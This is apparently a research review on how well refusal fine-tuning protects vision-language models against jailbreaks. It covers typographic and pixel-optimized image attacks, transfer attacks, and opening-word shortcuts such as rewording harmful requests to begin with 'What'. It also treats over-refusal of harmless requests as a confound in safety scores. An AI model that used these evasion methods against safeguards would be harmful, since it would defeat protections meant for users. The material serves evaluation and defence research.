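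Chakraborty and colleagues removed the miniJailBreakV prompts from the training data, so the model had not seen the exact test prompts. But the training and test prompts come from the same collection and use the same attack methods, so only the examples are new. Even the questions may be repeated, since JailBreakV turns 2,000 questions into 28,000 prompts, an average of 14 for each. Removing one prompt can leave the same question in the training data with a different picture or text jailbreak.

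Most of miniJailBreakV is probably new to the FigStep-trained model, although some of its images are in the FigStep style. Training on FigStep had almost no effect on the ASR for this collection, as measured by Llama Guard. The ASR went from 37.5% to 38.22% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 40.72% to 39.17% on LLaVA-1.6. This mostly shows that FigStep training did not help against text jailbreaks, because they make up most of the collection.

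Harmful text in a prompt also weakens it as a visual test, because the model can refuse without using the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this problem in existing multimodal safety benchmarks, where the text often reveals what is risky about the picture. Jailbreak in Pieces avoids this problem by keeping the text generic, so it remains the more informative of the two tests.

### What a leave-one-style-out test would look like

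A better experiment would train on several attack styles, leave one out, and test on the missing one. The researchers would then repeat this for each style. This resembles the position of a developer, who can train on every attack known today but will eventually face a new one. With four styles, the design looks like this:

| Safety training data | Typographic test | Related-picture test | Compositional test | Pixel-optimized test |
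|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| All four styles | seen | seen | seen | seen |
| All except typographic | **unseen** | seen | seen | seen |
| All except related pictures | seen | **unseen** | seen | seen |
| All except compositional | seen | seen | **unseen** | seen |
| All except pixel-optimized | seen | seen | seen | **unseen** |

Each cell would contain an ASR. The bold cells measure generalization, and the row for all four styles shows how much protection is possible when nothing is missing. For a given test style, let $A_0$ be the baseline ASR, $A_{\text{all}}$ the ASR after training on all styles, and $A_{\text{out}}$ the ASR when that style is left out. The share of the protection that survives is

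$$g = \frac{A_0 - A_{\text{out}}}{A_0 - A_{\text{all}}}$$

For example, suppose typographic attacks succeed 80% of the time at baseline, 5% after training on all styles, and 35% after training on all styles except typographic. Then $g = (80 - 35)/(80 - 5) = 60\%$, so 60% of the protection does not depend on training on typographic attacks. If training on all styles barely helps, $g$ means very little, as with the FigStep-trained model in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment.

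For the results to be meaningful, the same harmful questions should appear in every style, with separate questions for testing, so that differences between styles aren't caused by differences in topic. Every training set should also have the same number of harmful examples, with more from the remaining styles to replace those left out. Closely related attacks have to be left out together, because removing FigStep while keeping other pictures of written requests would at most test generalization to a new layout. Each held-out style also needs harmless questions in the same format.

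The table could have more rows for models trained on a single style, as Chakraborty and colleagues tried with FigStep, to show which styles teach the most general refusals. Transfer would quite possibly be uneven, with compositional training helping more against typographic attacks than typographic training helps against compositional ones.

### Do newer datasets separate training styles from test styles?

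Of the newer resources, *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a training set with a matching test. It sorts prompts into five cases by whether the image and the text are safe. An unsafe image can come with safe or unsafe text, a safe image can come with unsafe text, and a safe image and safe text can be either harmful or harmless in combination. The training set has 10,215 question-answer pairs and the test set has 4,031.

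Both sets contain all five cases, so HoliSafe doesn't hold any of them out. The cases also aren't attack styles, since Lee and colleagues put both FigStep and MM-SafetyBench under "unsafe image, safe text", even though FigStep uses images of text and MM-SafetyBench includes generated pictures. HoliSafe is still useful for testing models trained on narrower data. Lee and colleagues warn that an ASR near zero on a benchmark covering one or two cases doesn't necessarily show robustness. They report that models trained only on such data are especially vulnerable to unsafe images with safe text, a case that they say VLGuard does not cover.

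This is some evidence against broad generalization, although the older models may have seen some of the test images in training. About 64% of HoliSafe's images come from the training sets of VLGuard and two other collections, and Lee and colleagues then made their own split into training and test sets. If a VLGuard-trained model fails on an image it has already seen, the failure is more worrying than it would be on a new image, because only the request is new.

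Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) cover a much wider range of attacks in *OmniSafeBench-MM*. Their toolbox includes 13 attack methods, 15 defences and 50 risk categories, and they tested 18 models. They sort the attacks into five groups: optimized images, jointly optimized images and text, harmful content displayed in images, distorted or distracting images, and hidden intent. VLGuard is their example of a defence based on fine-tuning. The toolbox is for evaluation and does not define which styles a model may train on, but it could be used to fill in most of the table above because it can apply many different attacks to the same harmful request.

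An earlier benchmark, MMJ-Bench, comes close to measuring how well one fine-tuned model resists different attack styles. Ye and colleagues report that it tests VLGuard and three other defences against six attacks, three based on generated or typographic images and three on pixel optimization. The results can show where VLGuard's protection is weakest, but without models trained on other styles for comparison, a weak result may only mean that the attack is strong.

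*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) has enough ready-made attacks to train on. It contains 47,524 attack samples from five methods, labelled by method and by the model they were generated against. The smallest group has 1,889 samples and the largest 13,283. A researcher could leave out one method at a time, but two of the five rely on text in images, so a test of unseen typographic attacks would have to leave out both. Those two methods account for 21,550 samples, which would leave 25,974 for training.

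PHANTOM has no split of this kind. Its 7,826 harmful requests do not all appear in every style, since a full set for five methods and six target models would have about 235,000 samples, more than PHANTOM contains. To create a split, researchers would have to select requests that the styles share. They would also have to write harmless requests in the same formats, because PHANTOM contains only attacks.

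Some studies from 2025 and 2026 test on attacks missing from their training data, but most train detectors. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses no jailbreaks in training and tests on six visual attack methods, two of which optimize pixels. A second paper on the same detector, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), reports that a rival detector adapted to known jailbreaks generalized poorly to unseen ones. This resembles the worry about refusal training, but a detector only has to flag suspicious inputs, while a fine-tuned VLM has to respond to them appropriately. The first paper's safe and unsafe test inputs also come from different datasets, so a detector could do well partly by telling the datasets apart.

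*Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) trains detectors and other safety components on HoliSafe and keeps two other datasets out of training and calibration. One consists of the generated pictures from MM-SafetyBench. This dataset is new to the components, but its visual style is much less so, because HoliSafe also contains generated pictures paired with requests.

Ding and colleagues tested fine-tuning more directly. They trained InternVL2.5-8B on prompts with several images and found that attacks also succeeded less often on other safety benchmarks. But their training examples include written reasoning as well as an unusual image layout. To separate the effects of the two, they would need to train another copy on the same images with refusals without reasoning.

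## Does refusal training hold against pixel-optimized images?

Refusal fine-tuning gives only limited protection against pixel-optimized images, and much of that protection can disappear when an attacker optimizes an image against the fine-tuned model itself. Fine-tuned models often resist images optimized for another model, but this is weak evidence that they have learned to refuse, because models without refusal training often resist those images too.

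### Two tests that are easy to confuse

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the original model and $\theta_1$ the weights after refusal fine-tuning. Let $x^*(\theta)$ be the image that an attacker finds by optimizing against weights $\theta$, and $A(\theta, x)$ the attack success rate (ASR) of image $x$ on that model. A fixed image made before the fine-tuning and an attacker who adapts to it then give two different tests:

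$$\text{transfer test: } A(\theta_1, x^*(\theta_0)) \qquad\qquad \text{direct test: } A(\theta_1, x^*(\theta_1))$$

The image in a transfer test can also come from an unrelated model. With a perfect search, the direct ASR would be at least as high as the transfer ASR, because the search could have chosen the transferred image. Real searches are imperfect, so even a direct test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

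### Direct attacks on VLGuard-trained models

Zong and colleagues ran a direct test in 2024 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the attack by Qi and colleagues. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. A classifier checked the models' answers for six kinds of toxic language, such as insults and threats. The table gives the "any" rate, the share of answers with at least one of these kinds.

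| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary image | Optimized image | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.01% | 49.05% | 10.04 |
| Mixed fine-tuning with VLGuard | 19.33% | 41.50% | 22.17 |
| Post-hoc fine-tuning with VLGuard | 15.17% | 37.90% | 22.73 |

Both fine-tuned models still had lower rates than the original, but the attack raised their rates more than twice as much as it raised the original's. The advantage of mixed fine-tuning shrank by 62%, from 19.68 points to 7.55, and that of post-hoc fine-tuning shrank by 53%, from 23.84 points to 11.15. The true losses are probably slightly larger, because the paper gives the original model a rate of 40.96% for general toxicity alone, and the "any" rate can't be lower than that.

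The fine-tuned models probably lost so much of their advantage because the attacker's search used their new weights and could find the pixel changes that best undo the training. Training had not prepared the models for this, because VLGuard contains no optimized images and the loss does not reward a model for giving the same answer when pixels change slightly. The image encoder also stayed frozen, so small pixel changes shifted the image vectors as much as before. The models may have kept some advantage because toxic answers were less likely to begin with, and the limit on pixel changes may have stopped the search before it closed the whole gap.

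This test measures toxic language, which is not quite the same as compliance with harmful requests. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the released VLGuard models for compliance, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and no limit on pixel changes. They used Qi and colleagues' attack, which makes toxic sentences more likely in general, and ImgJP, which makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request. They also tested FigStep, which uses fixed images.

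| Attack | 7B, original | 7B, VLGuard | 13B, original | 13B, VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues' attack (40 requests) | 42.5% | 10% | 55% | 7.5% |
| ImgJP (100 requests) | 75% | 88% | 59% | 36% |
| FigStep (50 requests) | 40% | 2% | 46% | 0% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that VLGuard can't defend against white-box attacks. That is too strong for the first attack, which VLGuard made much less successful, but fair for ImgJP, at least on the smaller model. The difference may arise because refusal training mostly changes the opening words of an answer, and ImgJP targets those words. Luck may also have played a part, because each result for these two attacks seems to rest on a single optimized image. The rise in attack success on the 7B model from 75% to 88% is therefore not good evidence that VLGuard made it more vulnerable. The contrast with FigStep is clearer, since a model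 that refused 98% or more of FigStep's attacks could still fail on most of ImgJP's.

### Images optimized on another model

Images optimized to jailbreak one VLM rarely jailbreak another. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) studied more than 40 open VLMs with various image encoders, language models and training data. Optimization always produced an image that jailbroke the attacked model, and it took about as long whether or not the language model had received safety training. These images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

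The researchers found partial transfer only between very similar models. In one experiment, they built four VLMs from the same starting weights and gave three of them extra training data. An image optimized on the fourth raised the harmfulness scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the fourth itself. In another experiment, they optimized an image on a model after one pass through its training data, then kept training the model on the same data. The image stopped working on the later versions.

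This last result matters for refusal training because the extra training was not safety training. An optimized image relies on how one particular set of weights responds to many small pixel changes. Further training on any data changes those weights and may stop the image from working. So when an image made on the original model fails on a refusal-trained version, the model may have learned to refuse, or the change in weights may have been enough to break the attack. A good control would be a second copy of the original model, trained for just as long on only ordinary data. If the image failed on both copies, its failure would not be evidence that the refusal-trained model had learned to refuse.

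Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, report results that come close to this control. They optimized images on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested them on a version whose language model they had fine-tuned on general data. Without an attack, this fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from 0.38% to 45.38%. Images with the tightest pixel limit made the original model produce the attacker's chosen opening words in 84.68% of cases, but the fine-tuned version did so in only 3.53%. By that measure alone, a model that had lost many of its refusals would look robust. The images may still have had some effect, since the fine-tuned model failed to refuse 91.03% of the requests with them.

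The same researchers also fine-tuned the model on safety data. The transferred images still worked in 41.15% of cases when only the language model was updated, but never worked when the image encoder was updated as well. Since the safety data were the same, the difference probably comes mostly from changes to the encoder, not from better refusals. This result doesn't guarantee safety, because the study's main finding is that images made on a base model can still defeat its safety-tuned versions.

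There is also some evidence of transfer to unrelated models. *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that images optimized on open models had significant success on commercial ones. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable attacks despite serious efforts, but they do not claim that such attacks are impossible.

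Even when an attack with a transferred image succeeds, the optimization may not be the reason. Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MMJ-Bench*, compared optimized images with a blank one while keeping the harmful request in the text. Averaged over six open VLMs, requests with the blank image succeeded 44.5% of the time according to one judge. The averages for five kinds of optimized image ranged from 39.5% to 46.1%, and a second judge showed the same pattern. The optimization added almost nothing on average, perhaps because many of the images were optimized on other models. A defence could do well on such images just by refusing harmful text that comes with a picture.

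### Does adding noise to the refusal data help?

If small pixel changes weaken refusals, one remedy is to train on images that contain them. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) did this with random noise in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*. Their dataset, Robust-VLGuard, has 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones. Half of the safety examples come from VLGuard and half from a text-only safety dataset. The researchers paired 500 of the text-only examples with unrelated photographs. During training, each image had a 70% chance of receiving random noise. The researchers mainly updated the image encoder, which Zong and colleagues had left frozen.

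The training made random noise less effective. Before training, noise raised the rate of toxic answers by 6.7 points on InternVL2-8B, 2.4 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 9.3 on MiniGPT-4-13B. After training, the changes were +4.6, −1.3 and +0.5 points. Judging by the fine-tuned models' rates, the improvement mostly did not extend to optimized images with a pixel limit of 32.

| Model after Robust-VLGuard training | Clean image | Random noise | Optimized image |
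|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.6% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 16.5% | 53.7% |

Some benefit remained. A version of LLaVA trained on the original VLGuard reached 70.4% under the same kind of attack, about 8 points more. For MiniGPT-4, Wang and colleagues also attacked the original model, which reached 59.4%. The fine-tuned version was 18.8 points better than the original with a clean image, but only 5.7 points better with an optimized one.

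These figures may understate the risk. On InternVL2, raising the pixel limit from 32 to 64 reduced the attack's success from 70.6% to 57.3%. Every image allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so the search at 64 must have missed images that work better.

The rates are also not comparable with those of Zong and colleagues. With a clean image, the VLGuard version of LLaVA gave toxic answers 50.3% of the time in this study, but 15.17% in theirs after post-hoc fine-tuning. The two studies used different toxicity classifiers, which probably explains part of the gap.

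A simple calculation shows why practice with random noise helps so little. Suppose that a model's tendency to comply changes in proportion to each pixel value, with slope $g_i$ for value $i$. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ pushes some values in the attacker's favour and others against it, so most of the effects cancel, while an attacker can push every value the right way by up to $\epsilon$. The typical effect of noise and the largest possible effect of an attack are

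$$\text{noise: } \sigma \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i^2} \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |g_i|$$

If all $d$ slopes are equally steep, the attack's effect is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}/\sigma$ times that of the noise. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $d$ is 338,688. With the study's noise level of 0.1 and an attack limit of 32/255, the ratio is about 730. Real models are not this simple, but the example shows that a model can learn to ignore random noise and still be very sensitive to changes chosen by an attacker.

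The rates returned to roughly their clean level only when the researchers added a purifier, an image generator that partly rebuilds each picture before the VLM receives it. At the purifier's lightest setting, the rate fell from 70.6% to 33.4% on InternVL2, from 62.5% to 43.9% on LLaVA and from 53.7% to 13.6% on MiniGPT-4. On LLaVA, the purifier seems to account for most of the drop, since it also lowered the ordinary VLGuard version's rate from 70.4% to 51.1%, close to its clean rate. Noise training mattered more on MiniGPT-4, where the original model with the purifier alone still had a rate of 45.5%, compared with 34.8% for a clean image. The images seem to have targeted the VLM alone, so these results do not show how well the combination would resist an attacker who optimizes against both the VLM and the purifier.

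### Training against optimized inputs

Another option is to make the attacker's search part of training. SafeMLLM, a method by Yin and colleagues, repeatedly searches for input vectors that weaken the model's refusal of harmful text requests, then trains the model to refuse despite them. Some of these vectors take the place of an image, so the harmful training examples need no images.

This worked much better than VLGuard in direct tests. ImgJP succeeded 6% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B and never on the 13B version, and Qi and colleagues' attack never succeeded on either. FigStep's success rate also fell to zero on both models, even though the harmful training requests contained no typographic images. That looks like generalization to an unseen style, but the FigStep result alone can't rule out that the models refuse all pictures of text.

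The ImgJP result may also overstate how well refusal training holds, because its search ran for only 100 steps. Schaeffer and colleagues needed up to about 500 to defeat undefended models, so a longer search might succeed more often. Qi and colleagues' attack ran for 5,000 steps and still failed on both LLaVA models, which is stronger evidence of robustness.

SafeMLLM also trains on ordinary examples to keep the model useful. Without them, MiniGPT-4-13B refused so many harmless questions that its average helpfulness score fell from 6.81 to 2.10 out of 10. LLaVA-1.5-13B hardly changed, scoring 7.29 without them and 7.45 with them.

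## What cues do trained models use when they refuse?

VLMs trained on VLGuard rely heavily on the first word of a request when they refuse. Changing that word made the models answer many harmful requests and refuse nearly all harmless ones. This shows that refusal can depend on superficial cues, but because most of the evidence concerns text, it doesn't show that every unseen visual jailbreak style will succeed.

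### Why training rewards a shortcut

In an invented dataset of 2,000 requests, half are paired with refusals and half with helpful answers. The annotators meant to pair the harmful requests with refusals but made mistakes in 10% of cases. One writer produced most of the requests meant for refusal and often began them with "Share". Another wrote most of the rest and often began with "What".

| Request (invented data) | Paired with a refusal | Paired with a helpful answer |
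|---|---|---|
| Harmful, begins with "Share" | 882 | 2 |
| Harmful, begins with "What" | 18 | 98 |
| Harmless, begins with "Share" | 98 | 18 |
| Harmless, begins with "What" | 2 | 882 |

A model that refuses exactly the harmful requests matches the training data in 1,800 cases (90%), while one that refuses every request beginning with "Share", harmful or not, matches it in 1,960 (98%).

The loss shows the same preference. If a cue points to the right choice with probability $p$, and the model's confidence is also $p$, the average loss for choosing between a refusal and an answer is

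$$\ell(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is 0.69 for guessing, 0.33 for a model that uses only harm, 0.10 for one that uses only the opening word, and 0.06 for one that uses both. Once a model has learned to use the opening word, learning about harm lowers the loss by only about 0.03, compared with 0.37 without that cue. The shortcut therefore removes most of the training pressure to learn about harm.

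The model with the lowest loss uses both cues, and the middle rows of the table show what it does when they conflict. Only 18 of the 116 harmful requests beginning with "What" are paired with refusals, so the model refuses such requests about 16% of the time. It refuses harmless requests beginning with "Share" about 84% of the time. It makes both mistakes even though it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

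Real safety data should have fewer wrong labels. But if a model misclassifies 10% of requests, training pushes it toward easier cues just as wrong labels would, even when every label is correct. The first word of a request, for example, is much easier to detect than the harm in a picture.

### Opening words in VLGuard

VLGuard has a similar imbalance. In *Safety Mirage* (ICLR 2026), Chen and colleagues counted the first words of its training requests and found that "what" began more than 80% of the harmless requests with helpful answers. "Share" appeared only in harmful requests, where "can" was also common. This may reflect how GPT-4V phrased the two kinds of request.

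The researchers then reworded VLGuard's test requests so that the harmful ones began with "What" and the harmless ones with "Share", and gave both to models that Zong and colleagues had trained on VLGuard. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests and the proportion of harmless requests that the models refused.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ASR, original wording | ASR, one rewording | ASR, any of three rewordings | Harmless refused, original wording | Harmless refused, one rewording |
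|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.25% | 74.43% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 0.23% | 24.66% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% |
| Post-hoc fine-tuning | 0.23% | 25.34% | 46.83% | 2.69% | 90.83% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 442 harmful and 558 harmless requests. The mixed-trained model answered one harmful request in its original wording, 109 after one rewording, and 243 after at least one of three rewordings. (The paper's text gives 29% for one rewording, but 109 of 442 is 24.66%.) The number of harmless requests it refused rose from 25 to 512.

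Three independent attempts that each work 24.66% of the time would succeed at least once in about 57% of cases, close to the 54.98% observed with three rewordings. The extra attempts explain the higher figure without any stronger effect of the opening word.

Rewording also raised the untrained model's ASR, so it did more than defeat the safety training. One reason is that the untrained model went off topic less often, in 21.95% of cases instead of 30.09%. A fairer measure is the relative reduction in ASR from mixed fine-tuning on the same requests, which was 99.6% with the original wording, 67% with one rewording and 39% with three.

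Much of the protection disappeared, but the mixed-trained model still refused 70.14% of the harmful requests after one rewording. A model that relied only on the opening word would have answered nearly all of them, so "mirage" is too strong a word here.

### Is the opening word really the cause?

Unfamiliar phrasing alone does not explain the result. Rewording changes more than one word, so a set of ordinary paraphrases that did not begin with "What" served as a control. These remained ineffective even with repeated attempts.

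Requests beginning with "What" might still sound milder than other paraphrases. One of the paper's examples asks what someone could use to create a promotion, which sounds harmless without the picture. The judge makes this problem worse because it checked whether an answer was detailed and relevant to the question and image, not whether it was harmful, so a relevant but harmless answer counted as a successful attack. The actual share of harmful answers may be lower than 24.66%.

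The masking analysis avoids part of this problem. Chen and colleagues replaced individual tokens of a request with a blank placeholder and measured the probability of refusal. Masking "What" in harmful requests sharply increased that probability, while masking "Share" in harmless requests reduced it. In one harmless example about the type of drink in a picture, the model answered normally once "Share" was masked. Blank placeholders are unusual inputs, but they should not change the refusal probability in opposite directions unless the two words have opposite effects.

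The best evidence is probably the rise in refusals of harmless requests after a single rewording. This result did not depend on the relevance judge, and the untrained model's refusal rate did not change. The researchers also trained a model on LLaVA's usual data after a classifier had removed the unsafe examples, without adding any refusals. That model refused 0.36% of the harmless requests under both wordings, which suggests the cue came from the safety data. The 13B model with mixed fine-tuning behaved much like the smaller one, refusing 4.84% before rewording and 92.63% afterwards.

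For comparison, the researchers attached a string of 20 tokens, found by gradient search, to the harmful requests. Its ASR on the mixed-trained model was 5.54%, even with three attempts. The search used the original LLaVA-1.5-7B and a single harmful example, so the result shows how well the string transfers, not whether the fine-tuned model would resist text optimized against it directly. It also shows that a simple change based on the training data can work better than an optimized string made without knowledge of those data.

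### Other data teach other cues

If a model learns its cues from the data, it should learn different ones from a different dataset. Chen and colleagues found that it did with SPA-VL, a larger safety dataset that pairs each request with a preferred and a less preferred answer. "What" is the most common opening there too, but it often appears in requests where the preferred answer is a refusal. In a LLaVA model trained on SPA-VL, beginning harmless requests with "What" raised their refusal rate from about 39% to nearly 79%, the opposite of the word's effect after VLGuard training.

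The researchers used "please", which is rare in SPA-VL, to get harmful requests past that model. The attack success rate rose from about 12% to nearly 30% with one rewording and above 60% with many. This failure is slightly different because the model had not learned to associate "please" with helpful answers. Its refusals seem to have depended on familiar phrasing.

Text-only models learn similar shortcuts. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that safety-trained reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters relied on sensitive keywords and on the prompt templates common in their safety data. Removing the templates weakened their refusals, and the keywords made them refuse harmless questions.

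The wording of the target answer may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety answers for text models into a refusal statement and an explanation, and finds that formulaic openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues. Most of VLGuard's refusals begin with "I'm sorry", and Ding and colleagues suspected that this opening causes unnecessary refusals. This is plausible because many different harmful requests share the same first target words, so the model can lower its loss by using any feature those requests have in common to predict those words.

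In a related experiment, *Modal Aphasia* (2025) trained image-generating models to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for an unsafe concept. The models usually refused requests containing the word "feet" and never refused requests for safe concepts. But only one model ever refused requests that used the rare expression "secondary balance units", which also meant feet. The models had learned to refuse a name more than the thing it referred to, and a developer who did not know the rare expression would have had no reason to test it.

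Such shortcuts can be reduced. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied guard models, which classify other models' answers as harmful or harmless. In two training sets, an answer to a harmful prompt was almost always labeled "unharmful" if it contained a refusal phrase, so adding such a phrase to a harmful answer could change the guard's classification. Their remedy removed about 79% of the failures caused by refusal phrases at the start of an answer, while the guards kept their usual accuracy and still recognized most genuine refusals. For VLMs, Chen and colleagues propose unlearning as the remedy.

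### Do trained models also use cues in images?

Chen and colleagues repeated the opening-word tests on VLGuard images altered with noise, blur or colour changes, and the results hardly changed. The mixed-trained model's ASR with three rewordings stayed between 54.08% and 54.75%, compared with 54.98% on the original images. Its refusal rate on reworded harmless requests stayed between 90.86% and 91.22%. With the original wording, ASR never exceeded 0.45%.

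The experiment suggests that the effect of the opening word does not depend on fine visual detail, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that the learned associations are "modality-invariant". None of the changes gave the image a new role, such as carrying a written request or supplying half of a request split between image and text. The results therefore give little indication of how the model would respond to an unseen attack style.

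The paper's FigStep test is more relevant because it puts the harmful request in the image. With the usual accompanying message, FigStep never succeeded on the mixed-trained model. When an attack counted as successful if any of three messages beginning with "What" worked, the ASR was 20%, compared with 86% for the untrained model. The percentages fit a test of only 50 images, so 20% would be about ten successes. The protection against typographic images, which had seemed complete, therefore depended partly on the wording of the accompanying text.

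Most of the protection remained, though. On FigStep, mixed fine-tuning still reduced ASR by 77% after the rewordings, compared with 39% on VLGuard's own requests. The model must have used something besides the opening word, perhaps the harmful words in the image or the look of an image full of text.

VLGuard's images also contain a shortcut. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on coarse colour statistics. It separated safe from unsafe VLGuard scenes with an AUROC of 0.989, without recognizing any object. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random unsafe example above a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The numbers of images and requests in the study match VLGuard's test set, but the training images come from the same five collections.

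Colour can't be a complete shortcut, because VLGuard's harmless images also come with harmful requests. A rule that uses only the image can therefore reach at most 0.721 when classifying requests. A model could do better by refusing pictures that resemble the harmful ones and relying on the opening word for the rest.

The audit did not test whether refusal-trained models do this. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the image does not alone determine whether a model refuses. Their 442 harmful requests apparently all concern harmful images, a type that appears only with refusals in the training data, yet a single rewording made the model answer about a quarter of them. An image cue could still explain some of the 70% that it refused. There are other signs of image cues. For example, Ding and colleagues found that after VLGuard training, models often refused safe requests paired with a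 plain white picture.

Some of the clearest evidence of visual pattern matching comes from robot control. *HazardArena* (2026) tests vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. Training these models on equal numbers of refusals and safe demonstrations largely stopped hazardous actions that looked or sounded distinctive, such as putting something into an electrical outlet. The remaining failures mostly involved safe and unsafe instructions with nearly the same scene and movement. Robot control differs from answering questions, but a chat model faces the same problem when an attack resembles an ordinary request.

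In models with only their built-in safety training, Li and colleagues found at most nine neurons per model that controlled refusal of harmful images. Switching these neurons off reduced refusal by 2.8 to 40 percentage points on images from the same collection. On images from other sources, refusal changed by less than 4 points in seven of the eight models that had such neurons. The researchers suggest the neurons respond to surface features of one collection rather than to harm in general.

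There is also evidence that refusal fine-tuning teaches more than narrow cues. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary questions about an image with requests to locate something in it. Before fine-tuning, models refused the location requests much less often, even when the harm was the same. Fine-tuning on a mix of refusals and harmless examples that the models had answered themselves improved refusal on both tasks. It also helped on a safety domain absent from the training data.

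This training moved the models' internal representations of harmful requests towards the direction associated with refusal, while those of harmless control requests stayed near the harmless examples. If the models had reacted only to the format of a request, both would probably have moved. The held-out domain has only 164 items, and it tests a new kind of danger, not a new attack style. Still, the result suggests that refusal data with suitable harmless examples can teach a broader distinction than VLGuard did.

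### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model that relies on a shortcut to refuse can fail to do so even when it interprets the request correctly. The best-fitting model in the invented example can detect harm, but it gives more weight to the opening word. Something similar may happen when a VLM receives a harmful request in an unfamiliar visual form. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Why does weak-OOD help?* that mild image changes weaken refusal faster than they weaken recognition of harmful intent. Their tests covered models' built-in alignment, not the effect of added refusal data.

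Video models show a similar gap. *V-DEAL* (2026) asked six models about the harmful intent in 300 videos, and 1,619 of the 1,800 answers (89.94%) at least partly matched the reference explanation. So an inability to recognize harm can't be the only reason the models fail to refuse harmful videos. But a direct question about intent makes harm easier to recognize, and a model may not check for it when answering an ordinary request.

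Zhang and colleagues looked inside two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, for information about whether a picture and a request are unsafe together. Each group of four test cases paired a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe the scene and a request to act in it. Only acting in the hazardous scene was unsafe, so a rule that used only the picture or only the request could rank the unsafe case first at most half the time. A simple classifier applied to a middle layer ranked it first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL and 93.0% for SmolVLM2. Just before the models began their answers, the figures were 83.1% and 55.6%.

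At least in the smaller model, information needed for a good refusal was easy to read in the middle layers and much harder near the output. This does not prove that the model understood the danger, because the classifier may have done much of the combining of image and text. It still reached 93.0% and 85.9% when the researchers processed the image and the text separately and gave it both results. They also did not measure whether the models refused.

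The usual attack success rate (ASR) doesn't distinguish between failing to recognize harm and failing to refuse a harmful request. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) therefore scores each answer separately for harm recognition and refusal.

| | Model refuses | Model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer shows awareness of the harm** | genuine refusal | informed compliance |
| **Answer shows no awareness of the harm** | blind refusal | deflection |

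A model that reacts to an opening word or the look of an image would probably give blind refusals. Ordinary safety tests count these as successes, but the model may stop refusing when the cue is absent. A blind refusal doesn't prove that the model relied on such a cue, because a model trained to give a short, fixed refusal may recognize the harm without mentioning it.

The right fix depends on why a model answers a compositional attack. If it missed what the image and text mean together, training on more refusals of familiar attacks is unlikely to help much, and the model needs to get better at combining the two. If it describes the danger and answers anyway, it understands the request well enough, but training has failed to connect that understanding to refusal.

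## How much of the measured resistance is over-refusal or scoring error?

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, could account for about 5% to 80% of a trained model's measured resistance, depending on the test. Scoring errors don't explain why attack success rates (ASRs) on FigStep fall to zero after VLGuard training, but they make the rates before training hard to compare across studies.

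### Do trained models simply refuse more?

*The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) examines why VLMs seem both easy to attack and easy to defend. Part of the explanation it gives is that defences extend to jailbreak datasets absent from training, but also make models refuse harmless requests. A low ASR on a new dataset may therefore mean only that the model refuses more requests of all kinds.

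There is little evidence that fine-tuning defences extend to new datasets. Guo and colleagues' only results for VLGuard training are the zero scores on FigStep that Zong and colleagues had already reported, and their other results concern a defence that only adds a safety prompt. They also list typography among VLGuard's image sources, so FigStep was probably not an entirely new style for these models.

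Guo and colleagues tested for over-refusal by asking VLGuard-trained models to describe harmless pictures from VLGuard, and the models had a strong tendency to refuse. The models also often refused reworded MM-SafetyBench questions asked without the original pictures. This second result is weaker evidence because some of the questions make no sense without a picture, and declining to answer those isn't over-refusal. The researchers acknowledge this and focus on how the models' refusals changed from before VLGuard training.

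The caption result seems at odds with one from Chen and colleagues, whose VLGuard-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 4.48% of VLGuard's harmless test requests. The wording of the requests may explain the difference. These models had learned to answer requests that begin with "What", as most of VLGuard's harmless requests do, but a request to describe a picture does not begin that way.

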